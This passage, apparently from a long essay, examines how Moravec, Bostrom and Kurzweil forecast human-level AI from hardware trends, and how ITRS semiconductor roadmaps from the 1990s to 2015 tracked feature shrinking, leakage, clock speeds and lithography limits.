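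Kurzweil gave a similar date in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (Future and Cosmos blog, 2019) quotes his forecast that a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would roughly equal the brain in 2019.

### What the dates assumed about shrinking

Moravec expected existing techniques to keep shrinking chip features for the decade after 1997, to below 0.1 µm. He based this on research at chip companies, including working prototypes. By the end of that decade, he expected processor chips to exceed 100,000 MIPS. His feature-size forecast was close to the industry's schedule, which put a half-pitch of 100 nm in 2006 and 70 nm in 2009.

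For smaller sizes he expected a different kind of switch. A conventional transistor depends on the smooth flow of many electrons, and at very small scales the electrons' wave-like behaviour disrupts that flow. Single-electron transistors and quantum dots instead use the interference of electron waves to switch. In 1997 they worked mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero, because a little heat scrambled the interference pattern in devices of the size then possible. The pattern widens as the device shrinks, and at about 0.01 µm (10 nm) the switch should work at room temperature.

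Moravec thought these components might make circuits more than a thousand times as dense as existing ones, and possibly a thousand times as fast. He expected them to start appearing on chips towards the end of the decade. The 10 nm figure is the closest he came to the 10–20 nm target, but it is the size of one device rather than a half-pitch, and he did not say when factories would reach it.

His date did not depend on such a leap. If a chip did 100,000 MIPS in about 2008 and a home computer needed 100 million MIPS by 2030, speed had to grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in 22 years. That is one doubling every 2.2 years, slower than in any period since the war on his chart. Most of the fast growth he needed was in the decade for which he could cite prototype chips.

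Moravec knew that many engineers expected shrinking to end soon. He answered that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 µm. Experienced engineers had written then that:

- the details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them
- each component contained so few impurity atoms that chance variation would soon spoil most of them
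- stronger electric fields made atoms creep through the crystal
- neighbouring wires would interfere with each other
- chips would produce too much heat to remove

The industry dealt with these problems by using shorter-wavelength light, placing impurities more precisely, lowering voltages and improving insulators and heat sinks. According to Moravec, many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but engineers busy with established processes had barely noticed them. Once the need became urgent, companies spent heavily to bring them into production.

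In 1996, magazines and newspapers again reported that progress might end within a decade, this time because of features near 0.1 µm, electron tunnelling, crowded wiring, heat and the cost of factories. Moravec considered these warnings no more reliable than the earlier ones.

The failed warnings are good evidence that specialists underestimate solutions from outside their own field, but weaker evidence that each old remedy can be used again. One remedy was to lower the voltage, and Dennard and colleagues had shown in 1974 that a transistor leaks more at a lower voltage. Moravec's answer on factory costs is also incomplete. He argued that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller quantities and "less cheaply", but more expensive chips would slow the growth in computing per dollar, which his forecast date depended on.

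Bostrom was more pessimistic about silicon than Moravec was. He wrote that "present silicon technology" would reach its physical limit in about 2007, and that Moore's law probably had little predictive power after about 2012. Doubling might continue beyond 2012, but forecasts of it would have to be based on what was physically feasible, and their timing would be much less certain. Both dates were in the first version, Bostrom (1997).

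He gave no feature size for the limit of 2007, but he may have had in mind the 100 nm barrier that the 1997 roadmap warned of. He thought that special masks might allow lines of 0.13 µm with ordinary light, and that EUV light or X-rays might print finer ones. An electron beam could write the parts of a chip where speed was crucial, but this would be slow and expensive. New materials such as gallium arsenide might also allow smaller transistors than silicon.

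Several of his other suggestions did not require smaller features at all:

- more layers of circuitry on each chip
- larger wafers, and larger chips that tolerate some faulty parts
- many moderately fast processors working in parallel, which suits brain-like computation

For this reason Bostrom proposed redefining Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Density and speed had risen together until then, so the choice of definition had hardly mattered, but he thought it might matter later.

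Under the new definition, the forecast can still hold after features stop shrinking, but the evidence for it is weaker. The industry's roadmaps were plans for denser chips, and gave little reason to expect cheaper computing once density stopped improving. Bostrom's dates for 10^14 operations per second fall before or close to the date he gave for silicon's limit, but his dates for 10^17 all fall after both that date and 2012, so they depend on a successor technology arriving in time.

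Kurzweil's 1995 speech is the only one of these forecasts that assigns part of the growth to a particular line width. Over three decades, he expected eight doublings from narrowing lines to 40 nm and ten more from stacking a thousand layers of circuits into a cube. He expected superconducting circuits, which give off no heat, to make the stacking possible. The 1994 roadmap's pace would have reached 40 nm in about 2015 and about 12 nm in 2025, so Kurzweil assumed less shrinking than the industry was planning. His forecast depended much more on the thousand layers, for which the industry had no comparable plan.

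By 1999 Kurzweil was treating the end of feature-size shrinking as unimportant. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he expected silicon to reach its limit in about 2020 and another technology to take over at once, as the philosopher John Searle reported in The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil based this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that computing has grown exponentially through a series of technologies. In *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s, he counted five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.

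In the same interview he agreed that Moore's law would run out in about 12 years, with transistors only a few atoms wide. That was several years earlier than he had predicted in the book, but he still expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power in about twenty years. He was wrong about the width, since the 1997 roadmap's half-pitch for 2012 was 50 nm, or about 250 silicon atoms, and only the insulator under the gate was due to be a few atoms thick.

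| Forecast | Date | What the author extrapolated | Part played by feature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: $1,000 computer, 10^14 | 2020s | computing per dollar | supports growth until about 2008 |
| Bostrom: best supercomputer, 10^14 | 2004–2008 | speed of the fastest machine | silicon may be enough |
| Bostrom: best supercomputer, 10^17 | 2015–2024 | speed of the fastest machine | silicon is not enough |
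| Kurzweil (1995): personal computer, 2 × 10^16 | 2020 | density and speed of chips | 8 of 18 doublings by about 2025 |
| Kurzweil (1999): $4,000 computer, 2 × 10^16 | 2019 | computing per dollar | little, since another technology takes over |

Slower shrinking would delay these dates only if it also slowed the growth in computing power per dollar or in the power of the largest machines. Moravec's and Bostrom's earlier dates were the most vulnerable to such a slowdown, because both relied on silicon for the years just ahead. The greater risk to the later dates was that no new technology would replace silicon.

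### Larger budgets and specialised chips

Buyers can also get more computing power by spending more, or by using chips designed for one task. Neither Moravec nor Bostrom expected much from either approach. Bostrom noted that a US government machine with twice the power of the record holder at the time would cost $94 million, and inferred that even "massive extra funding" would help only modestly in the short term.

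David Villa, another commentator on Moravec's paper, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer just to prove that human-level intelligence was possible. Moravec answered that the cost would be hundreds of millions, because such a machine needs staff and upkeep, and that too few people thought it would pay off. He added that computing power grows in proportion to the money spent but exponentially with time. He was content to work towards AI "around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner.

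His experience with specialized hardware had been poor. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on the Connection Machine CM-2, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation did 20. He had seen other specialized machines take about five years to become usable, by which time general-purpose computers offered the same power for less.

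Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, thought this might change. Software could rewire some chips, and he guessed that a $20 chip of this kind could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess processors. A desktop computer with less than $6,000 of added parts might then match Deep Blue, and could switch to other tasks. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998 and only the programming was missing. He was extrapolating from chess, where the computation divides into small identical jobs, and he had not built the machine.

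### Whether intelligence would follow the hardware

The weakest step in the argument was the inference from hardware to intelligence. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the growth of computing power "paced" the arrival of intelligent machines. As evidence, he wrote that a robot's program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track more complex patterns with 10 MIPS, and follow a road with 100 MIPS.

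He also used computing power to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS. Computing became far cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, and researchers went from using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

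This history supports a link between computing power and results, but it also shows that cheap hardware can produce intelligent machines by the forecast dates only if somebody spends enough on using it. By Moravec's figures, computing per dollar rose about a thousandfold in two decades without giving a typical AI researcher a faster machine.

Hanson found Moravec's argument intriguing enough to consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but asked which computer's power determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the most powerful computer in the field, Moravec needed to show how powerful such computers had been between 1960 and 1990.

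Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. They included chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they expected these problems to need too much computing power. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would not bring the same progress on the problems they had chosen.

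Moravec replied that the pioneers of AI had made "a giant mistake" by imitating only conscious reasoning. He thought most human intelligence was unconscious and needed both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress "under current circumstances". He hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply the experiments and data.

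Moravec made his position more precise with a model. A thousand researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The hardware is ready in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the others makes it ready in year 19, and keeping only 125 makes it ready in year 17. With ten researchers on $10 million machines, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

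Hanson pointed out that the model leaves out what matters most for software, which is how many experiments are needed and how that number depends on researchers and computers. If adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became affordable, then hire millions of people. Without an estimate of the experiments, the model gives a date only for the hardware, and the forecast depends on the assumption that the research will be finished in time.

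Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, objected that speed had been oversold before, when the Fifth Generation project advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform and little came of it. Moravec answered that a human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, whereas AI's computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. This comparison makes it plausible that early AI lacked the necessary hardware, but not that adequate hardware would be enough.

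Bostrom and Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. Bostrom argued that the cortex is fairly uniform and adaptable, so a programmer might need to copy only its basic structure and a few learning rules, and the system could learn the rest from experience. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough to do this by about 2012, based mainly on the progress of computational neuroscience over the previous 15 years.

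Kurzweil expected a longer gap between the hardware and machine intelligence. In the early 2000s he called the software the more controversial part of his forecast, and allowed up to 30 years for a complete map of the brain and working models of its regions. According to the publisher's note to *The Singularity is Nearer*, he first predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 in his books of 1999 and 2005. That is ten years after the date he gave for a $4,000 computer with the power of a brain.

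## Shrinking ahead of schedule and the end of rising clock speeds, 1998 to 2007

Between 1998 and 2004 the half-pitch of leading memory chips shrank faster than the roadmaps of the 1990s had forecast, so forecasters moved their dates for 10–20 nm circuits earlier. Processor clock speeds rose to about 3 GHz by 2005, then levelled off because engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistor. Feature size therefore became a poorer guide to speed.

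By then the roadmap had become international. In April 1998 the Semiconductor Industry Association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the five partners published full editions of the ITRS in odd-numbered years from 1999. According to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts worked on that edition.

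### From three years to two

The 1994 roadmap allowed three years for each generation. The last column of this table shows when memory makers reached production under the strict definition introduced in 2003, which requires customer qualification.

| Half-pitch | 1994 roadmap | 2001 edition | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | 1998 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | 2000 |
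| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 90 nm | about 2008 (interpolated) | 2004 | 2004 |

By the strict count, the step from 350 to 250 nm took the expected three years, and each of the next three steps took two. In 2004 the industry was about four years ahead of the 1994 schedule. Paolo Gargini likewise reported in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* that the historical three-year cycle had shortened to two years.

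Many companies introduced new generations of chips sooner, mainly to limit the cost of increasingly large chips, according to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005). From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, memory makers put four times as many bits on a chip every three years. Shrinking features to 0.7 times their previous size only doubles the density, so the chips kept getting bigger, which eventually made each new generation less profitable.

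ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) gives the prices behind this change. Before 1999, customers got four times as many functions every three years on a chip that cost 1.4 times as much. The 1999 edition proposed twice as many functions every two years at a constant price. The cost per function falls almost equally fast in both cases:

- old model: 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.35 after three years, a fall of about 29% a year
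- new model: 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 after two years, also about 29% a year

The new model avoids more expensive chips, but density has to double in two years instead of three.

Every edition of the roadmap from 1999 to 2007 forecast that memory would soon return to a three-year cycle. The 2000 update considered three scenarios for the years after 2001, and all three assumed this return. Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, presented the same forecast at a summer school in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, with the remark "so we have said before".

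By 2007 the slowdown seemed to have begun. The 2007 edition dated the 65 nm DRAM half-pitch to that year, three years after 90 nm, and said even this date might be slightly early. Processors had taken about two and a half years per generation since 2000. Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, was still on a two-year cycle and had reached a smaller half-pitch than DRAM.

### Why the recorded dates moved

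The earlier dates for 250, 180 and 130 nm came partly from a looser definition of production. The 2000 ITRS update was the first to require a second company, and the 2003 edition explicitly required customer qualification.

The 2001 date for 130 nm was also a projection. The 1999 edition had given 2002, but the roadmap committee moved it up to 2001 because new generations seemed to have arrived two years apart, in 1995, 1997 and 1999. When ITRS collected data from memory makers in 2003, it changed the date back to 2002. The correction left the two-year cycle after 1998 intact but removed the apparent acceleration between 1995 and 1998.

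Company announcements caused further confusion. In 2003 several makers of logic chips announced "90 nm" production, although the metal half-pitch on their chips was 110 to 120 nm. The roadmap committee asked leading manufacturers and learned that some of the announcements referred to the average of half-pitch and printed gate length. The roadmap's 2003 edition listed these as 120 nm and 65 nm for processors, which gives an average of 92.5 nm.

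Some companies also announced a new node when they had doubled the number of functions on a product, which a better layout can do without smaller features. In 2005 the committee stopped using the node as the roadmap's main measure of progress, and it has since listed DRAM, processors and flash memory separately.

### New dates for 10–20 nm

The 2003 edition was the first to list a half-pitch within the 10–20 nm target, 18 nm for DRAM in 2018. It listed a physical gate length of 7 nm for the same year. The table gives the first listed year for each size. The 2001 and 2003 editions skip some later years, so small differences between editions mean little.

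| Edition | Last DRAM half-pitch listed | DRAM half-pitch ≤ 20 nm | Physical gate length ≤ 20 nm | Physical gate length ≤ 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 35 nm in 2014 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 22 nm in 2016 | – | 2010 | 2016 |
| 2003 | 18 nm in 2018 | 2018 | 2009 | 2015 |
| 2005 | 14 nm in 2020 | 2017 | 2009 | 2015 |
| 2007 | 11 nm in 2022 | 2017 | 2009 | 2015 |

The 1999 edition listed only printed gate lengths, which were to reach 20 to 22 nm in 2014.

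On a three-year cycle starting from 90 nm in 2004, half-pitch would reach 20 nm in 2017 and 10 nm in about 2023. At the pace of the 1994 roadmap, the industry would have reached those sizes in about 2021 and 2026–27. The new dates are about four years earlier because the industry was already about four years ahead in 2004, and the forecasters did not expect it to gain any more time after that.

A continued two-year cycle would have brought the dates forward much further. On such a cycle lengths halve every four years, so starting from 130 nm in 2002 gives:

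- 20 nm: 4 × log₂(130 ÷ 20) = 10.8 years, or about 2013
- 10 nm: 4 × log₂(130 ÷ 10) = 14.8 years, or about 2017

These two dates are extrapolations, and none of the editions forecast them for DRAM or processors. The 2007 edition came closest, with a forecast that flash memory half-pitch would reach 20 nm in 2015 and 10 nm in 2021. Flash half-pitch is easier to shrink because it is measured on parallel lines without electrical contacts between them. The lithographers estimated that a two-year lead for flash was only as hard to print as a one-year lead for DRAM.

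Estimates of the smallest workable transistor had also fallen. In the mid-1990s the National Academies had estimated 25 nm. In September 2001 James Meindl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote in *Science* that silicon had the potential for at least 20 more years of exponential progress, according to KurzweilAI's *The nanoelectronic road ahead* (2001). He thought transistors with two gates could have channels about 10 nm long, with silicon 3 nm thick and an insulator of about 1 nm.

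Meindl expected chips with more than a trillion transistors if factories could mass-produce such small structures economically. His analysis made a 10 nm channel more plausible, but it was not evidence that factories would make one by the roadmap's date of 2015.

### The red brick wall

The roadmap's tables still used red cells for requirements that nobody knew how to meet, yellow cells for those with known solutions, and white cells for those whose solutions manufacturers were already refining. Engineers called the point where red cells blocked further progress the "red brick wall". Kahng informally defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research and development.

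The 1999 edition placed the wall at a half-pitch of 100 nm, which it expected in 2005, and warned that it could stop further shrinking by then. The 2001 edition warned that the industry could reach the wall as early as 2003, because it expected 100 nm that year. Faster shrinking left researchers two fewer years to find the missing solutions.

According to the 2001 edition, some readers misunderstood the red cells. For some of these cells, experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed method. For others, they agreed that the industry would never reach it, either because engineers would find a way to do without it or because progress would end. The edition called it "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain regardless of its colour.

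Memory makers found the solutions that were missing in 2001 in time to reach 90 nm in 2004. But the 2001 edition also set targets for 2016 of a 0.4 V supply voltage and a clock speed of nearly 29 GHz, and later editions abandoned both.

The foreword to the 2001 edition was more specific than the earlier warnings about 100 nm. It said the materials used in ordinary transistors were beginning to show their fundamental limits. New materials might extend the transistor's life by another five to ten years, a strategy the foreword called "equivalent scaling" because it would improve performance as shrinking had done. For the period 10 to 15 years ahead, the foreword recommended research into devices that could replace the transistor.

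### Leakage below the threshold voltage

Dennard scaling requires lowering the voltage in step with the transistor's dimensions. Leakage made this impossible, because a transistor never switches off completely.

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate exceeds a value called the threshold voltage. Below it, the gate maintains an energy barrier between source and drain, but a few electrons always have enough heat energy to get over it. Lowering the gate voltage raises the barrier and reduces the current exponentially. At room temperature, a tenfold reduction takes at least 60 millivolts (mV), however small the transistor is. When the gate is at zero volts, the leakage is therefore roughly

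leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage ÷ 60 mV)

Lowering the threshold by 60 mV makes a transistor leak about ten times as much while it is supposed to be off. The plans for high-performance processors in the 2001 edition, as Kahng presented them, show how quickly this adds up:

| Planned value | 2001 | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1.2 V | 0.7 V | 0.4 V |
| Threshold voltage | 0.19 V | 0.05 V | 0.003 V |
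| Gate insulator thickness | 2.2 nm | 1.3 nm | 0.9 nm |
| Current when on, per µm of transistor width | 926 µA | 1,091 µA | 1,507 µA |
| Leakage when off, per µm of transistor width | 0.01 µA | 1 µA | 10 µA |

From 2001 to 2016, the threshold voltage was projected to fall by 187 mV and leakage to rise a thousandfold. That is about 62 mV for each tenfold rise in leakage, close to the theoretical minimum.

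A single transistor leaks very little current, but a processor has a great many of them. Suppose a chip has a billion transistors, each 0.1 µm wide and all switched off. With the 2001 values, they leak 1 ampere in total and give off 1.2 watts. With the 2007 values, they leak 100 amperes and give off 70 watts. Real chips would leak less, since designers can use leaky transistors only where speed matters and cut the power to idle parts of the chip, as Kahng recommended.

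Lowering the supply voltage while keeping the threshold high makes transistors switch more slowly, because the current a transistor delivers depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Designers who wanted faster chips therefore had to accept either more leakage from a lower threshold or more heat from a higher supply voltage.

### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

Electrons also leaked by tunnelling through the thinning insulator under the gate, as engineers had warned in the 1990s. By 2001 this layer of silicon dioxide was approaching a thickness of 2 nm, about ten silicon atoms.

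The ITRS judged that year that layers thinner than 2 nm leaked too much for many devices that must use little power in standby. The problem was worst for battery-powered devices, because their transistors are idle most of the time. Engineers could not simply stop thinning the layer as they shortened the channel, because the gate would then control the channel less well and more current would flow when the transistor should be off.

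*The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* points out that thinner insulators also needed lower supply voltages to remain reliable. At the same time, leakage below the threshold increased the drawbacks of lowering the voltage.

### Why smaller no longer meant faster

Supply voltages fell from 5 V in the early 1990s to 1.2 V in about 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, and rising leakage then limited further cuts. TechSpot's *Rising power density and heat threaten the future of advanced semiconductors* also dates the end of practical voltage reductions to the mid-2000s. The roadmaps show the same change, with the supply voltage forecast for 2016 rising from 0.4 V in the 2001 edition to 0.8 V in the 2005 edition.

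The effect on speed follows from the power that a chip uses for switching:

power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

(The formula assumes that each transistor switches equally often per clock cycle.) When lengths shrink to 0.7, the number of transistors per area doubles and the capacitance of each falls to 0.7. The rest depends on the voltage:

| Voltage multiplied by | Power per area if the clock rises 1.4-fold | Clock change that keeps power per area constant |
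|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Dennard scaling) | × 1.0 | × 1.4 |
| 0.85 | × 1.5 | × 0.97 |
| 1.0 (no voltage cut) | × 2.0 | × 0.7 |

Kahng gave the middle value, 0.85, as the voltage step that designers were using to gain speed. Even with that step, a chip had to run hotter or stop getting faster. With no voltage cut, a chip full of equally busy transistors has to run 30% slower after each shrink to use the same power. Leakage, which the table omits, makes this worse.

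Manufacturers let chips run hotter for a while, but cooling and packaging limited how far this could go. The 2005 edition allowed a high-performance processor with a heat sink 167 watts in 2005 and 198 watts from 2008 onwards. Once power stopped rising, the main benefit of a shrink was more transistors.

Designers could still use the extra transistors for more processor cores, each of which runs its own instructions. Kahng argued in 2002 that using several cores at a lower clock speed and voltage saves power overall. He contrasted this with "Pollack's rule", the observation that a more complex processor design takes two to three times the area of the previous one but performs only 50% better. Two copies of the old core take twice the area and do up to twice the work.

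The gain depends on dividing work between cores, which many programs of the time could not do. The 2007 edition still adopted this approach, with the number of cores doubling every other generation. Computing power per chip could therefore keep growing without faster clocks, but programmers had to do more of the work.

### A new gate insulator

Tunnelling through the gate turned out to have the solution that the 1997 roadmap had called for, a new insulating material that can be thicker and still control the channel equally well. The control depends on the gate's capacitance:

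capacitance per area = κ × ε₀ ÷ thickness

Here ε₀ is a physical constant, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. If a material has five times the κ of silicon dioxide, a 5 nm layer of it gives the gate as much control as 1 nm of silicon dioxide. The thicker layer leaks far less if the material is otherwise about as good a barrier. Engineers call such materials high-k insulators.

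The 2001 edition forecast that low-power chips might need a high-k insulator by around 2005, and Kahng expected high-performance chips to follow in 2007 or later. The gate also had to change. Manufacturers made it from polysilicon, a form of silicon with added impurities, and metal was the likely replacement. The part of a polysilicon gate next to the insulator loses its mobile charge, which has the same effect as a thicker insulator and would have cancelled the benefit of the high-k insulator.

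Researchers had started looking for suitable materials in the mid-1990s. They understood the problem well, but finding a combination that worked took years of trial and error. Intel began selling processors with high-k insulators in 2007.

The new insulator removed one obstacle to shrinking by reducing tunnelling through the gate, but it did not restore Dennard scaling. Leakage between source and drain still depended on the threshold voltage and the temperature, so the supply voltage could not go back to falling as fast as it had before.

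### The clock-speed forecasts

While voltages were levelling off, the roadmap's clock-speed forecasts went up. The figures are for the fastest local clock on a processor:

| Edition | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6.7 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz | – |
| 2005 | 9.3 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 73.1 GHz |
| 2007 | 4.7 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 12.4 GHz |

To calculate them, the design group used a simple model. In each clock cycle, a signal passes through a chain of logic gates, so

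clock speed = 1 ÷ (gates in the chain × delay per gate)

Through the 1990s, clock speed had doubled with every generation. Faster transistors provided a factor of about 1.4, and designers provided another 1.4 by splitting each operation into more, shorter steps, with fewer gates in each. A clock cycle lasted 32 standard gate delays at 180 nm and 24 to 26 at 130 nm.

Designers could not keep shortening the chain for long. A clock pulse needs at least six to eight gate delays to form properly, and storing the result between steps also takes time. Kahng put the practical minimum at 14 to 16 delays, so designers could not halve the chain again. The 2001 edition therefore stopped assuming that clock speed would double with each generation.

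The following editions fixed the chain at 12 delays and assumed that the clock would rise with transistor speed, at a target rate of about 17% a year. Kahng's slides describe this as the historical rate that the roadmap aimed to maintain, and Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) explains that targets for performance and leakage drove the transistor projections. The 73 GHz for 2020 is the 2007 figure of 9.3 GHz after 13 years of growth at the target rate.

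The 2005 edition's own numbers conflict with that figure. Between 2005 and 2020, half-pitch was to shrink from 80 to 14 nm, voltage to fall from 1.1 to 0.7 V, and clock speed to rise 14-fold. If capacitance falls in proportion to half-pitch, capacitance per area rises 5.7-fold, and the power for switching changes by

5.7 × (0.7 ÷ 1.1)² × 14 ≈ 32

The power allowed for a chip of the same size rose by only 19%. This is a rough estimate, because designers can leave much of a chip idle and fill more of it with memory, which uses less power. Even so, they would have had to cut power by a factor of about 27.

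In 2007 the ITRS cut its forecast for clock speed growth from about 17% to 8% a year, which meant that clock speed would double in about nine years instead of a little over four. It explained in a footnote that clock speeds had recently been rising more slowly, and that designers would have to give up some speed to keep each chip within an affordable 200 watts. The ITRS kept its target for transistor speed growth at 17% a year, so it was now assuming that designers would not use all the speed available.

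### Did the industry see it coming?

Sebastian Nickel later compared the editions to find out whether the industry had foreseen the end of rising clock speeds. He concluded that engineers had known about the physical problems long before they became critical, but had been much less certain whether anyone would find solutions.

The 1974 paper by Dennard and colleagues discussed leakage below the threshold, which had since become textbook material. In 1995 Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They discussed both kinds of leakage and expected neither to cause much trouble before then, which was a fairly accurate forecast of when the difficulties would start. The 2001 roadmap also warned about leakage.

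Nickel was puzzled that the roadmap's clock-speed forecasts did not reflect this knowledge. The 2001 edition gave three reasons why clock speed could no longer double with each generation, and the 2003 and 2005 editions gave four. One of them concerned heat, but only as an argument against splitting operations into ever shorter steps. The roadmap did not list the maximum power of the whole chip as a reason until 2007.

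He also thought that the voltage forecasts had become much more pessimistic in 2007. This seems to have happened earlier, since the tables in the 2005 edition already gave 0.8 V for 2016. So the contributors had stopped expecting rapid voltage cuts two years before they lowered the clock-speed forecast. This makes the 2005 clock figures harder to explain, because the slower fall in voltage should have been enough to lower them.

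One possible explanation is that the figures were targets. The 2001 edition says its main tables came partly from a business strategy of keeping chips improving at their historical rate. The tables were meant to counteract the working groups' tendency to become conservative about their own fields. A high figure could therefore stay in the tables until the evidence against it was overwhelming.

Nickel emailed several people in the industry to ask whether the roadmaps had failed to predict the slowdown or had kept ambitious targets until they clearly could not be met. Most who replied discussed only the technical causes. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to judge between "wishful thinking" and "hard facts". He wrote that predicting the future was difficult and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". He thought that Texas Instruments had given up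 too early.

Nickel took this to mean that the best bet depends on the possible gains and losses as well as the odds. A chipmaker that prepared for faster clocks and did not get them wasted some research money, while one that stopped preparing could lose its market if competitors succeeded. An optimistic target could therefore make sense for a chipmaker even if it was unlikely to be met. Someone who used the same figure to predict future computer speeds had no such reason to prefer an optimistic one, and would have expected processors in 2020 to run at about six times the speed forecast in the 2007 edition.

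## Delays and new transistor designs, 2008 to 2018

As half-pitch approached 20 nm, printing became the main obstacle to further shrinking. The light that factories used had too long a wavelength to print the lines in one exposure, and its replacement arrived about a decade late. Transistors also had to change shape, because a flat gate could no longer control a very short channel.

At the start of this period, forecasts still showed features shrinking quickly. The 2009 ITRS forecast a metal half-pitch of 14 nm and a gate length of 5.6 nm for logic chips in 2020, according to Hoefflinger's *ITRS* (2011). Allan's (2010) draft summary of the same edition showed logic half-pitch shrinking on a two-year cycle until 2013 and overtaking DRAM at 45 nm in 2010.

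Instead, the half-pitch of logic chips stayed at 40 nm from 2010 to 2013, Edwards (2014) reported in *Latest ITRS underlines slowdown in interconnect and IC scaling*. The 2013 ITRS then assumed a three-year cycle, which halves the half-pitch every six years. At that rate, it would fall from 40 nm in 2013 to 20 nm in 2019 and 10 nm in 2025. A return to the two-year cycle, which the roadmap committee still thought possible, would have brought it to 20 nm in 2017.

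ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) gave three reasons for the slowdown. Very thin copper wires had too much resistance and were hard to make. New process generations restricted chip layout so heavily that designers gained little from them. Printing a layer in several exposures made the wires less predictable, so designers had to leave wide safety margins.

### The limit of 193 nm light

The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

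half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA is the machine's numerical aperture. The factor k₁ depends on the mask, the illumination and the resist. Engineers can lower it, but not below 0.25 for parallel lines.

The best 193 nm machines are immersion scanners, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Light that would reflect back into the lens at a boundary with air can pass into water, and this raises the NA from about 0.93 to 1.35. The formula then gives:

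- at the theoretical limit, k₁ = 0.25: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nm
- at a more practical k₁ = 0.28: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm

The second result is the half-pitch at which logic chips stalled in 2010.

Immersion had already postponed the end of optical lithography once. The 2001 ITRS predicted that optical lithography would last through the 65 nm generation, with the help of a new 157 nm light source, and fail at 45 nm. The 2003 edition moved the predicted failure to 32 nm and mentioned immersion as a possibility. Water shortens the wavelength of 193 nm light to about 134 nm, so immersion gave chipmakers a shorter wavelength than the 157 nm source would have, and they could keep their existing lasers.

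Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) traces failed predictions of the end of optical lithography back to 1977 and 1986. After 2010, engineers extended the technology again, but by printing each layer several times instead of sharpening the image.

### Printing one layer in several passes

Suppose a factory needs lines with a half-pitch of 20 nm, but its scanner can print no finer than 40 nm. In one form of double patterning, the factory prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the missing lines in between. The second set must be aligned precisely with the first, because an error of 3 nm makes the gaps between the lines alternate between 17 and 23 nm instead of all being 20 nm.

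Another form avoids this problem by using the sides of temporary lines:

1. The factory prints temporary lines with a pitch of 80 nm.
2. It covers them with a thin film and etches the film off the horizontal surfaces, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line.
3. It removes the temporary lines. Each has left two walls, so the pitch is now 40 nm and the half-pitch 20 nm.

Repeating the process with the walls as temporary lines is called quadruple patterning, and it gives a half-pitch of about 10 nm. But the method makes only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires.

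ITRS (2015) matched the printing methods to half-pitch as follows. The list leaves out experimental alternatives, such as materials that arrange themselves into fine patterns.

| Half-pitch | Methods |
|---|---|
| 20–30 nm | 193 nm light, double patterning |
| 14–20 nm | 193 nm light, quadruple patterning; or EUV, one exposure |
| 11–14 nm | 193 nm light, quadruple patterning; or EUV, double patterning or a higher NA |

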